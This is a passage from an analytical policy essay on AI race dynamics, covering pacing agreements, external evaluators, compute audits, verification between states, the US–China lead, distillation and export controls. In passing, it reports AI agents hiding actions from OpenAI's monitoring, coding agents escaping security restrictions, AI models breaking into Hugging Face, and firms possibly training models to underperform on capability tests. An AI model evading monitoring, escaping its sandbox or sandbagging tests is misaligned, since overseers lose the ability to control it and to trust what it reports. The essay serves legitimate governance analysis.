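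Even then, each firm would rather stop second, and both may hold out for a while. The shorter the delay in getting news, the less a firm gains by outlasting its rival. When that delay is short, the extra risk that firms take on while holding out shrinks roughly in proportion to it.

All of this assumes that each firm knows its rival is willing to stop. When firms doubt this, faster news can make things worse. Take the same example with a disaster rate of 1, and suppose each firm sees only an 8% chance that its rival would ever stop. Stopping together is so valuable in this example that even an 8% chance can be worth a gamble:

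- If news takes a little more than 2.3 units on average, there is an equilibrium in which both firms stop immediately.
- If it takes between 0.56 and 2.3 units, every equilibrium is a race to disaster.
- If it takes less than 0.56 units, a firm may gain by stopping first, since a willing rival would soon follow.

Moderately fast news does harm because a firm loses little by waiting for it. Each firm can keep racing until it has confirmation that the other has stopped, and if both wait for confirmation, neither ever gets it. Very fast news removes most of the disadvantage of stopping first, but the firms still need to trust each other. In the example, even instant detection guarantees only that two willing firms have at most about a 30% chance of racing forever.

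The trap is probably milder for the pauses AI companies have tried so far, because a company that can start again risks less by stopping first than one that stops permanently. The result still favours agreeing on a common date for a pause over waiting for inspectors to confirm that the other side has stopped.

### Where a rival stands and what it is doing

In older models, by contrast, more information seems to make a race more dangerous. "Racing to the Precipice" (Armstrong et al.) models an AI race in which teams take more risks when they know how capable they and their rivals are. If that holds for AI companies, evaluators could do harm by revealing how close the competition is.

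Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, generalise Armstrong's model for two states racing to build a dangerous military technology. Each state chooses its safety level once, and more safety lowers its performance. The state with the better performance is more likely to win, whereas in Armstrong's version it always wins. How much a lead matters depends on m, the decisiveness of the race. If one state's performance is 0.1 higher, it wins about 52% of the time when m is 1 and over 99% of the time when m is 50.

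Publishing both states' capabilities leads them to compete less if they are far apart, but to cut safety drastically if they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is usually larger, so public information is safer than each state knowing only its own capability. The exception is a highly decisive race, which is the kind that Armstrong and his co-authors studied.

In the race for the atomic bomb, the American government did not know how far Germany had got, so knowledge of German progress could not have a calming effect. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail.

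These models conflict with the Fudenberg–Koh result because they involve a different kind of information. In a race with a single decision, a developer can use news about a rival's position only to judge whether cutting corners is likely to win, since nobody can respond afterwards. In a continuing race, news about a rival's conduct lets a developer match a speed-up, and expecting that response discourages rivals from speeding up.

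An evaluator could report how capable each company's models are or whether each company is keeping to the agreed pace. A report that two companies are a month apart might prompt them to speed up, while a report that both have kept to the pace would reassure them. This suggests that evaluators should certify compliance and keep detailed scores confidential. They can't separate the two completely, since anyone who sees a company's capability on two dates can work out its speed. When OpenAI published its models' perplexity scores, it gave its rivals information about both its capability and its speed.

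### Evaluators inside the companies

AI companies have gradually allowed more outside scrutiny. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, which OpenAI called the first exercise of its kind. They tested only publicly released models, so the exercise could not have exposed secret progress.

From February 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the AI agents they use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risk that such agents could operate outside their developers' control. METR states that, apart from redactions noted in the report, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. The AI Futures Project points out that the report doesn't put a number on the risk, which a regulator would need in order to enforce a limit on it.

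Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, launched the auditing organisation AVERI in January 2026. In its founding framework, AVERI sets out four levels of assurance and argues that credible audits depend on deep, secure access to information that companies don't publish, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

METR and Redwood Research tried out deeper access at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. Each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. Both researchers had company escorts on site and used devices that never left the building, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers found a flaw that could have let AI agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring system. They also found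 a possible way for the company's coding agents to escape security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive material from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. The pilot therefore worked well as a security review but was less useful for informing rivals.

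On 16 November, two months after Altman promised to match Anthropic's offer of employee-like access, OpenAI announced agreements with four AI safety and research organisations.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | One run; narrower than METR had proposed |
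| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Depending on the assessment, the access includes source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The terms for publication have improved since the summer. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redaction affects its conclusions. It may publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something,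 Apollo can report the refusal.

Critics say this is not what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the four can read Slack, the messaging system where staff discuss their work. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

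OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet. It said that it expects to deepen these relationships and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

Mowshowitz welcomes the four choices and thinks the programme could lead to something better. But he observes that none of the assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers an evaluator's main job. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work.

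For a pacing norm, this gap matters more than the missing Slack access. An assessor can judge whether a model is trying to deceive people without knowing how fast the company is advancing. METR will study OpenAI's largest run, but a company could secretly speed up by using another run or putting more AI agents to work on its research. To detect this, someone would have to examine the whole company and be allowed to report what they found.

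Reports also take time. METR and Redwood published their summary 72 days after the summer pilot ended. If one unit of time in the Fudenberg–Koh example were a year, that lag would be about 0.2. Pacing would still be sustainable at a disaster rate of 0.9, but at 0.6 the lag would be more than twice the limit. An evaluator who could alert a regulator the same day would remove most of this delay.

Companies have a good reason to restrict access, since an evaluator who learns their secrets might later work for a rival. The AI Futures Project suggests that AI systems could do some of the auditing, because a company can erase an AI system's memory after it reports its findings. The companies would have to agree on an AI auditor they all trusted.

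### Auditing computing power

A compute audit measures how much of a company's computing power goes to each use, as the minimum shares described earlier would require, and doesn't rely on reading the company's conversations. The measurement has to be precise. If a rule leaves a company 5% of its computing power for improving its models, an auditor who can measure each use only to within five percentage points might miss a doubling of that work.

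Auditors could start with the company's own records, and the AI Futures Project lists several ways to make these harder to fake. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a chip that can sign a statement about which program it ran. A zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove a claim about a calculation without revealing the model or the data. The group thinks companies would struggle to defeat such tools without physically tampering with their own data centres, and it considers such tampering unlikely. But it expects embedded auditors backed by the government to be enough within one country, so these tools would be an extra safeguard.

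Auditors could also install network taps, which monitor the data passing between machines. A badly designed tap would expose customers' private conversations, although technical measures might reduce this problem.

Even a perfect audit of computing power would miss better training algorithms, which let a company build a stronger model with the same machines. Direct capability tests can catch some of this progress, especially if the company can't prepare for them. MINT Research describes a test by the industry group MLCommons that keeps some questions hidden, and quotes Google DeepMind staff as writing that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". Hidden questions make it harder to train a model to do well on a particular test, or to do badly on it, as a company close to a capability limit might want.

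### Employees who speak up

A secret speed-up at a frontier developer would be hard to hide from the people who work there. Suppose 100 employees know about a breach and each has a 2% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it is 87%. If only ten people know, the chance falls to 18%. A company can therefore protect a secret by sharing it with fewer people, and keeping that group small becomes easier as AI systems take over more of the research.

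Fear of losing their job makes each person less likely to report a violation. Before the November announcement, OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during a safety collaboration with outsiders. Mowshowitz takes no position on whether the dismissals were justified but thinks they could discourage others from talking to evaluators. All three researchers see OpenAI's programme as a retreat from Altman's promise and think the company can easily hide things under it. They know the company from the inside, though they also have reason to be angry with it.

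The AI Futures Project proposes both interviewing employees and protecting those who come forward. If auditors routinely question everyone instead of waiting for volunteers, managers can't easily tell who revealed a breach, and a nervous employee has to lie to keep the secret rather than just stay silent. Under the arrangement with Apollo, by contrast, OpenAI approves most of the contacts in advance.

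Courts can force a company to produce documents that a voluntary evaluator could not demand. California sued OpenAI in November. According to ITPro, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". The lawsuit may eventually bring out OpenAI records that confirm or refute this. But lawsuits often take years, so they are better suited to punishing an old breach than to exposing a current one.

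### Verification between states

A government that wants to cheat has more options than a company. It can tamper with machines in its own data centres, interfere with the supply of chips and silence its officials. It would also be harder for the United States and China to agree on auditors than for the US government to choose them alone. The AI Futures Project therefore wants verification for an international agreement to be built into hardware.

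Data centres could be refitted to run existing models but not train new ones. Network taps could help to check this, since chips training a large model together usually exchange far more data than chips answering customers' questions. The distinction is less clear in reinforcement learning, where much of the work is running a model to produce attempts at a task. A state could collect these attempts in a data centre that passed inspection and use them for training somewhere else.

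This equipment isn't ready. The group thinks that an agreement reached without preparation might require each country to shut down most of its AI chips for a time, because nobody could check how they were being used. With preparation, a reliable system might start relatively quickly. The group doesn't estimate what the hardware would cost, how long it would take to develop or how much computing power it would miss.

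Dark compute is computing power that escapes an agreement altogether. The tighter the agreement, the less dark compute a cheater needs to gain an advantage. If each country could use 5% of its declared computing power to improve models, a hidden stock equal to another 5% would double the computing power a cheater could use for that work. Under a complete pause, even a small hidden data centre would put the cheater ahead. Data centres for frontier training are harder to hide than small ones because they are large and use a great deal of electricity. The group wants governments to limit dark compute now, before large amounts of it exist.

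Declared chips can also be dangerous. If an agreement collapsed after years of restraint, each country would have a large stock of unused computing power that it could suddenly put into a race. Partly for this reason, *AI 2040*, the group's longer plan for an international agreement, has each side threaten to destroy the other's computing power, but this can't deter work in a data centre that nobody has found.

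The group would also make all AI research public under an international agreement. Inspectors would have less to check, and companies would have less reason to do capability research that their rivals could read. Publishing everything unilaterally would be much less attractive for the United States, since Chinese companies would get the results without giving anything in return.

### A ban without inspectors

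The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors to check whether states comply. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its secret weapons programme. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, or over 100 according to Emery-Xu and colleagues. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western governments suspected the truth but could not prove it. In 1989, Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the programme's institutes, defected to Britain and described the programme. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak.

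The violation went undetected for about a decade and a half, until an insider revealed it. A fatal accident had not exposed it, because outsiders could not inspect the site and the government gave another explanation for the deaths. A developer whose AI system caused damage during secret training could likewise blame an ordinary software fault if nobody else had access to the records.

Negotiators worked on an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention from 1995 until 2001, when the United States rejected their draft. American officials argued that the system would not catch cheats and would put military and commercial secrets at risk. AI companies now worry that evaluators would put their secrets at risk too.

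Limits on AI development should be easier to verify in some ways than a ban on biological weapons. A weapons laboratory can be small and look like a vaccine plant, while frontier training needs huge numbers of specialised chips. But counting chips is not enough to detect a violation, because the chips that serve customers can also train a forbidden model.

Despite the convention's weakness, states have rarely used biological weapons. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the explanation that such weapons are quite likely to infect the side that uses them. This resembles the top of the Fudenberg–Koh range, where fear of the danger itself makes a firm hold back even if nobody is watching. Soviet leaders broke the ban on developing and storing the weapons, which seemed to them much less dangerous than using them.

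## Whether caution hands the lead to less careful actors

The Soviet Union kept developing biological weapons after it had promised to stop. A country that slows its AI development may fear that China will likewise break a promise to slow down, or never make one. This fear became a leading argument in Washington against Amodei's call for a slowdown. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the United States could not have a moratorium on AI development without losing its edge to China, according to Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*. President Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*. He also called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, and people who share that view see no benefit in a slowdown to offset its disadvantages.

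Other people make this argument while taking the danger of AI seriously. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage, and that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". He also wanted the United States to build a large enough lead that it could give up part of it to work on safety. The investor Marc Andreessen made a simpler case in an essay against AI safety regulation, calling Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI" (quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*).

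The objection depends on four premises:

- A less careful rival is close behind the leader.
- The rival will not slow down.
- The world would be less safe with the rival in front.
- The leader's slowdown does not slow the rival.

The rival could also be another American company. Anthropic made a similar argument about its competitors when it dropped its pledge to pause. But a US law could bind every American developer at once, so China is the harder case.

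### How far behind China is

The American lead over China looks smallest in test scores. In March 2026, the best American model was only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one, according to a Stanford University report cited in La Opinión's *El plan de Anthropic y OpenAI para desacelerar la IA* (2026). But scores don't show how long China would need to catch up. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and never by less than four.

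Narrower comparisons give similar figures. Epoch has estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are about four months behind the frontier. The UK AI Security Institute, comparing only cyber tasks, found two Chinese models four to seven months behind.

These figures may understate the American lead. Epoch dates each model by its public release, and American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. For this reason, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* would add about two months to the lead. The AI Futures Project puts it at four to eight months.

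China is close enough behind that the United States could lose its lead if it paused AI development for long. Whether it would also lose its lead through a shorter or partial slowdown depends on how fast each country moves in the meantime.

### How long a lead lasts

Suppose the leader is four months ahead, meaning its rival would need four months at its usual speed to reach the leader's present position. If the leader then moves at half its rival's usual speed, it loses half a month of its lead every month, and the lead lasts eight months. If the rival also slows to three quarters of its usual speed because it has fewer new models to copy, the lead shrinks by only a quarter of a month each month and lasts sixteen months. In general, the time a lead lasts is its length divided by the difference between the two speeds.

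The useful measure for safety is how much later the leader reaches a given capability than it would have at full speed. A leader that works at half speed for eight months makes four months of full-speed progress, so it gains four months for safety work. The table applies the same calculation to a seven-month lead.

| Leader's speed | Rival's speed | A four-month lead lasts | Time gained | A seven-month lead lasts | Time gained |
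|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | Full | 4 months | 4 months | 7 months | 7 months |
| Half | Full | 8 months | 4 months | 14 months | 7 months |
| Stopped | Three quarters | 5.3 months | 5.3 months | 9.3 months | 9.3 months |
| Half | Three quarters | 16 months | 8 months | 28 months | 14 months |

If the rival keeps its full speed, the leader gains time equal to its lead, whether it stops or slows down. If the rival slows too, the leader can gain more time, and it gains more from a partial slowdown than from a complete stop. But the table assumes that the rival slows equally in both cases. A complete stop would probably slow a copying rival more, because the rival would soon have nothing new to copy.

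The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. These estimates imply that the group expects Chinese progress to slow to between a third and two thirds of its usual speed.

A leader that slows down until its lead is gone ends up level with its rival, possibly just as the technology becomes most dangerous. In Armstrong's model of an AI race, if capabilities are public, halving the leader's advantage also halves the highest level of safety it can maintain while staying ahead. Slowing down therefore reduces overall risk only if the safety work done in that time outweighs the extra danger of a closer race afterwards.

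A leader could slow down and still stay ahead by spending only part of its lead on safety. In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, Amodei gave the example of spending six months of a two-year lead this way. The same proportion of a seven-month lead would be less than two months. The AI Futures Project suggests that the United States could speed up again if Chinese dominance seemed imminent. That would require good information about China's secret progress, and companies that had moved staff and computers to other work might need time to return to full speed.

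On these figures, the United States acting alone could hardly gain the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for, unless its slowdown also slowed China considerably or its lead were longer.

### How much China learns from American models

Chinese developers rely partly on work that American companies have already done. One method is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. ChinaTalk compares the overall advantage of following to drafting in cycling, where a rider saves energy by staying behind the leader. A follower can wait until American companies have shown which techniques work, or buy training data a few months later for much less money. It may also pick up research ideas from blog posts, gossip or spies.

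The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation cuts the lead of American developers over Chinese ones by about 6.5 months. Leading American developers have access to about 16 times as much computing power, which by past trends should put them about 13 months ahead. The remaining 6.5 months are close to the gap that Epoch measured, which gives the estimate some support. But the direct evidence, which includes experiments that the Chinese company DeepSeek ran with its R1 model, is thin, and other estimates vary widely. ChinaTalk tentatively puts the value of all forms of drafting together at somewhat more than 6.5 months.

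There is better evidence that Chinese companies try hard to copy. In February 2026, Anthropic disclosed about 16 million exchanges in which Chinese companies had harvested answers from its models. MiniMax accounted for roughly 13 million of them and concentrated on agentic coding, in which a model writes and tests software with little supervision. In September, Anthropic described an Alibaba campaign of 151 million exchanges. These counts don't show how much the copies improved, but Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites a former ByteDance researcher as saying that Chinese developers use distillation as a shortcut instead of building their own supply of training data.

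ChinaTalk considers what would happen if American companies held each new model back for an extra six months. Chinese companies would lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the true gap between them might stay the same or even grow. However, this would delay only releases, and American companies could continue to build more capable models in private. A precautionary norm is also meant to cover the danger from those models.

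A limit on computing power would slow development itself. The institute's figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the lead would be lost. If a 16-fold advantage in computing power gives a 13-month lead, each halving of that advantage shortens the lead by about 3.25 months. The table assumes that Chinese companies don't change their own use of computing power.

| Computing power US companies keep for development | Advantage over China | Lead before any copying |
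|---|---|---|
| All | 16 times | 13 months |
| Half | 8 times | 9.8 months |
| A quarter | 4 times | 6.5 months |
| A tenth | 1.6 times | 2.2 months |

The loss would build up gradually, since the relation describes long-run gaps. Giving up half the computing power removes only a quarter of this lead, which fits ChinaTalk's conclusion that such restrictions would use up a good part of the American lead but probably not all. Cutting computing power to a tenth, as in the earlier example of minimum shares for customers and safety research, would leave very little of the lead. Chinese companies could then erase most of what remained by copying, so a rule that strict would be hard to maintain for long unless China took part.

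American companies are also trying to stop the copying. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and look for suspicious patterns of use. Anthropic's early evidence suggests that this has cut the data available to distillers by 90–99%. In OpenAI's tests, attempts to recover hidden reasoning succeeded less than 1% of the time, down from 54%. But Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the defences. In coding, a distiller can still see the finished code and the steps the model took, and can run the code to check whether it is worth copying. Resellers in China also offer access to Claude through foreign servers, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data.

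If the defences against distillation work, China will fall further behind whether or not the United States slows down. A slowdown would then do less to hold China back, because Chinese companies would already have lost access to the models they had been copying. The United States would start the slowdown with a longer lead but lose it faster. The estimates of how much China gains from distillation and how much a slowdown would set it back therefore overlap, and adding them would count the same effect twice.

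Theft could matter more than distillation. *Against racing to AGI* rates AI companies' security at level two or three on a five-level scale, where level five means security against the best-resourced state attackers. It argues that they probably couldn't reach level four or five with a few months of quick fixes. If China can steal an American model soon after it is finished, an American sprint also speeds up China. The AI Futures Project argues that slowing capabilities while rushing to improve security might even leave the United States with a larger lead at superhuman levels of ability. This would work only if companies used the time for security. Their use of the 2026 pauses to repair their test environments suggests that they might, but guarding against their own models is a different task from guarding against a foreign intelligence service.

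A slower American industry could also help China in ways these estimates leave out. La Opinión points out that Chinese companies would have time to improve their chips and win customers abroad, and cites estimates that some Chinese models cost 60–90% less than American equivalents. ChinaTalk expects a slowdown to cost American companies revenue but doubts that Chinese companies would gain all of it.

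The claim that an American slowdown would not affect Chinese progress is probably the weakest of the four premises. But nobody has observed how a slowdown would affect China, because no American slowdown has lasted long enough. A year's breathing space is an informed guess, and a government that relied on it would need to watch Chinese progress closely.

### Using chips to make restraint affordable

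Anthropic wants to lengthen the lead over China before giving any of it up for safety. Testifying to the US Senate for the company, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and the tools for making them the "single most significant, controllable factor" in whether China closes the gap. In May 2026, the company wrote that tighter export controls and action against distillation might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

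Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as the American chip designer Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Another study estimates that with stricter controls, the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. Some Chinese executives say the chip shortage is their main constraint. Anthropic also disputes the idea that a shortage makes Chinese researchers more inventive, since finding better algorithms takes many experiments, each of which needs computing power.

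Export controls on chips protect only part of the American advantage. US prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models on restricted chips in data centres in Southeast Asia, which is legal because American law covers the sale of chips but not their remote use. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to change this, but by May the Senate had not passed the bill.

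Closing the offshore route has drawbacks. *The Jensen Huang Panic*, a December 2026 column in the Hindustan Times, argues that offshore access was a deliberate trade-off that kept Chinese companies from giving their business to China's own chipmakers and may have let the United States observe some of the data going in and out. The column also cites a Reuters report that renewed controls on chips and distillation were visibly slowing Chinese progress within weeks. If so, the controls work quickly, but a few weeks is too short to show much about how China will adapt.

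Anthropic has a commercial interest in keeping Chinese competitors back, which is a reason to check its figures but doesn't make its argument wrong. The argument is incomplete, though, because a longer lead makes a slowdown possible but doesn't guarantee one. Anthropic describes the competition as a contest without a finish line, and a government that sees it this way can always find a reason to save its lead for later. The United States was already several months ahead when Trump rejected a slowdown. A commitment to use a fixed part of any additional lead for safety would connect chip controls to restraint, but current export controls include no such commitment.

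### Whether China would keep racing

The controls also affect how China sees a slowdown. Qi, writing in the state-run Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who see little difference between Americans who want to slow down and those who don't, because both want to contain China. China Daily, another state newspaper, called Amodei's plan a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". State media have their own reasons to present the proposal this way, but the goal of keeping China behind is real. Amodei wrote in September that pacing should not sacrifice the American lead, and in November he again supported both talks with China and "holding the line on export controls".

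Falcucci, in *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, thinks the controls may be sound but that Amodei's language makes cooperation less likely. It is hard to invite a government to negotiate while describing it as a grave danger. Falcucci would emphasise what both sides stand to lose, as American and Soviet negotiators did in talks on limiting strategic weapons. Anthropic, however, believes that talks are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead. A large lead would give China more to gain from an agreement that narrowed it, but also more reason to suspect an agreement that made it permanent.

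It is unclear whether China is racing towards AGI. Transformer argues that the American story of a race may misrepresent China's priorities, and that the story has been useful to companies. In 2018, for example, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting American work on areas like facial recognition would cause the US to fall behind Chinese competitors. China announced in 2017 that it wanted to be a world leader in AI by 2030. Its current AI+ programme focuses on using AI throughout the economy, which a country could do with models some way behind the frontier. But China has also spent tens of billions of dollars on AI and chips, and its leading companies clearly want better models.

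The shortage of chips limits how China could respond. A country that is already developing AI as fast as its computers allow can't accelerate much when its rival slows down. It could still refuse to slow down, and would have a strong reason to refuse if its government believed AI would decide the balance of power.

*Against racing to AGI* sets out this reasoning as a game with invented payoffs. If two countries both hold back, each gets 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The paper then argues that people who favour racing underestimate its dangers, and lowers each country's payoff from 2 to 1 when both race. That change doesn't remove the dilemma, because racing still gives a country 1 instead of 0 if the other races, and 4 instead of 3 if it doesn't.

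The paper's case therefore also depends on its claim that a country racing alone gains less than people think. If that payoff fell from 4 to 2, the countries would be in an assurance game, and each would do better to hold back if it thought the other was more than 50% likely to do so. The paper accepts that racing may be right for a country that is certain its opponent will race, but calls such certainty implausible, partly because each country's conduct influences the other's.

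Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman reach a similar conclusion in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), which calls the situation a trust dilemma. They start by assuming that superintelligence would let one country dominate the others, which is what makes racing attractive. If governments believe this, each has a reason to attack a rival that is about to succeed. Racing also makes it more likely that nobody controls the finished system. And if the winner does control it, a small group may gain more power than democratic institutions can restrain.

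During President Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further discussions, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Amodei welcomed the incident channel.

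An incident channel could stop one government from mistaking an escaped AI system for a deliberate attack, but it wouldn't limit how fast anyone develops AI. The December column in Hindustan Times found little evidence so far that China wants to manage AI jointly with the United States. A verified agreement would be hard to reach in any case, for the reasons discussed under verification between states.

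China might still adopt its own limits without a treaty. The AI Futures Project thinks China could follow an American slowdown because it also wants AI to be safe. If it did, America's experience with such limits would help both countries design a formal agreement. It is plausible at present that China will not slow down, but this is partly because the United States refuses to.

### Whether winning the race would make the world safer

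The case against a Chinese lead combines two dangers, careless development and deliberate misuse. Anthropic reports that, as of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results, and none had published tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers. When the US government's AI testing body used a common method of bypassing safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Chinese companies also often release open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove.

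These results support the claim that Chinese developers are less careful about misuse, but they don't show which country is more likely to lose control of an advanced system. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July were American, and Chinese companies may not have built, or may not have reported, models capable of the same thing.

Anthropic's other concern is what the Chinese government would do with an AI system that worked as intended. Authoritarian rulers have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and AI might remove that limit. China already uses facial recognition and mass surveillance of communications in Xinjiang. Anthropic also warns that the first government to get a model that can find and combine software flaws could use it against its rivals.

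Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. It is unclear how a small advantage in model quality would turn into military domination, when manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics also matter. And if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh all of these factors, Bauschard sees no reason to assume the United States would still control it.

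*Against racing to AGI* argues that very advanced AI might let a country dominate one that has today's models, but not one whose models are only slightly behind. In that case, a lead of a few months wouldn't give either country control of the world. That gives countries less reason to fear being overtaken briefly, although AI that speeds up its own development might turn a short lead into a long one.

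The paper also questions whether the winner would be safe. Even AI that reliably obeyed its owners could help a small group seize power, provoke a frightened rival into starting a war, or disrupt society faster than institutions could adapt. People might also gradually hand so much authority to AI systems that they could no longer take it back. Reducing these dangers requires laws and agreements, which take time to make. Racing leaves less time for them and for technical safety work. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it.

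In *AI Is Not an Arms Race* (2023), AI researcher Katja Grace compares AI development to a crowd standing on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could reach the riches by walking carefully, but someone may sprint because another person might sprint first. Being in front doesn't help if the ice breaks. The winner of an AI race could be the AI itself, whereas in an ordinary arms race the side with more weapons at least gains an advantage over the other.

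Her argument is strongest if a disaster is likely. An example with invented numbers shows how it depends on the alternatives. Suppose a safe American win is worth 1, a safe Chinese win is worth v, and a disaster is worth 0. If the United States races, it has a 90% chance of finishing first and there is a 30% chance of disaster. If it slows down, its chance of finishing first falls to 60%, but the chance of disaster falls to 15%. The expected values are:

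- Racing: 0.7 × (0.9 + 0.1v)
- Slowing down: 0.85 × (0.6 + 0.4v)

Slowing down is better if v, the value an American places on a safe Chinese win relative to a safe American one, is above about 0.44. If slowing down reduced the chance of disaster only to 25%, v would have to be above about 0.78. If copying and theft mean that the United States is just as likely to win after slowing down, slowing down is better for anyone who prefers a safe Chinese win to a disaster.

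Andreessen and Grace could both accept this calculation and still disagree, because they would use different numbers. Someone who considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction should set v at 0, which in this example favors racing. But many of the feared harms of Chinese dominance, such as repression and censorship, would leave survivors who might one day reverse them.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival

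A country could also try to stop its rival from racing by threatening to destroy the rival's work. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) and called it mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A country that saw its rival making a dangerous bid for superintelligence would start with spying and covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run. If that failed, it could escalate to open cyberattacks and finally to physical attacks on data centres. Because each side knows the other can do this, neither should expect to win by racing.

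A leader that can credibly threaten to disable a rival's data centres can slow down without trusting that rival or keeping a long lead. *Against racing to AGI* considers it plausible that sabotage or a missile strike could halt work in a data centre almost immediately, and doubts that companies could currently prevent this. The same threat applies to the United States, so it would discourage an American sprint as much as a Chinese one.

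But AI progress is harder to see than a missile launch. A government would have to decide how much progress justified an attack, and its rival would have to know that threshold. Developers might spread their work over many sites, and a stolen copy of a model would survive if the original data centre were destroyed. If a government feared that its rival was nearly finished, it might attack on weak evidence.

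The country under attack might then retaliate with more than sabotage, and AI could make such a crisis harder to contain. *Against racing to AGI* warns that AI might help a country locate its enemy's nuclear submarines and missiles, which would tempt that country to strike first and lead the enemy to put its forces on higher alert. Faster military decisions would also leave less time to use a hotline.
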